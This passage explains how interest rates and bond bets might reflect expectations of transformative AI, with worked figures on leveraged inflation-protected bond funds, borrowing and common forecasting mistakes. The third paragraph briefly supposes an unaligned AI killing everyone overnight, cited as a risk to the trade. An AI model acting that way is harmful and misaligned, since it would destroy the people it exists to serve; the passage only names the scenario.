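One fund of long-term inflation-protected bonds had a duration of 20 years, so Chow and colleagues calculate that a 3-point rise in yields would cut its value by 60 percent. Multiplying duration by the rise in yields overstates the loss when the rise is large, and a bond with a single payment in twenty years would fall by about 45 percent. They also calculate a gain of 162 percent on a fund that gains 3 percent for every 1 percent the bonds lose. But such funds apply that multiple to each day's return, so they can lose money over a year in which yields fluctuate but end where they began.

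An investor who thinks transformative AI is fairly likely may still expect little profit from the bet. Suppose she sees a 50 percent chance of transformative AI within ten years, and a 50 percent chance that, if it comes, other investors will recognize it while money still matters. She then has a 25 percent chance of a 45 percent gain, for an expected gain of 11.25 percent. If holding the position costs 1 percent a year for ten years, her expected profit over the decade is 1.25 percent, with a 75 percent chance of a loss.

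Chow and colleagues name two main risks of betting on higher yields. Yields could fall first and force the trader to close the position, or an unaligned AI could kill everyone overnight before the market reacted. They argue that the second risk is a reason not to trade only for people who expect an extremely sudden takeoff and also doubt that investors would see it coming.

People may decline the bet for other honest reasons. AI shares may offer a better return on the same belief. Someone who thinks AI will lower yields by frightening workers into saving should make the opposite bet. An employee of an AI company may already have most of their wealth tied to its success. Professional traders may be unable to place the bet at work. One commenter wrote that Jane Street, a trading firm, does not make multi-year bets on interest rates, so an employee with this view would have to leave and raise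 hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere. Another doubted that many people would wait ten years for a fortune if they expected only three years of normal life afterward to spend it.

Borrowing avoids some of these problems because it pays off even if market prices never adjust. The borrower could spend the money now or give it away, for instance to AI safety research. Suppose someone would normally borrow at a real interest rate of up to 3 percent, and sees a 4 percent chance each year that the debt will stop mattering. That person should accept a rate of up to about 7 percent (1.03/0.96 = 1.073). Many personal loans have higher rates than that, and a borrower who is wrong about AI still has to repay them. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI has a good reason to save instead.

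The challenge is strongest against people who claim near certainty. Someone who sees a 95 percent chance of transformative AI within five years, expects it to make money worthless, and still pays as much as possible into a pension probably doesn't believe what they say. But their behavior is evidence only about their confidence. A profit on the bet is no better as evidence about AI, because yields can rise for other reasons.

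### Common mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows |
| --- | --- |
| Treating a calm market as proof | The estimate drops to almost zero, with no figure for how often markets would miss a coming shift |
| Accepting only one kind of evidence | Low yields in 2022 count against short timelines, but high yields in 2026 count for nothing |
| Averaging yields instead of bond prices | A 20% chance of explosive growth supposedly adds 5 or 6 points to a thirty-year yield |
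| Counting related prices separately | The estimate moves about as far with the tenth chart as with the first |
| Mixing definitions | A date for AI passing a set of tests becomes a date for 30% growth |
| Using the same evidence twice | The starting probability comes from forecasters who had already allowed for market prices |
| Ignoring the date | A calm thirty-year bond lowers the estimate for 2045 as much as the estimate for 2028 |
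| Choosing the signal afterwards | The analyst names the price that should have moved only after seeing which ones did |
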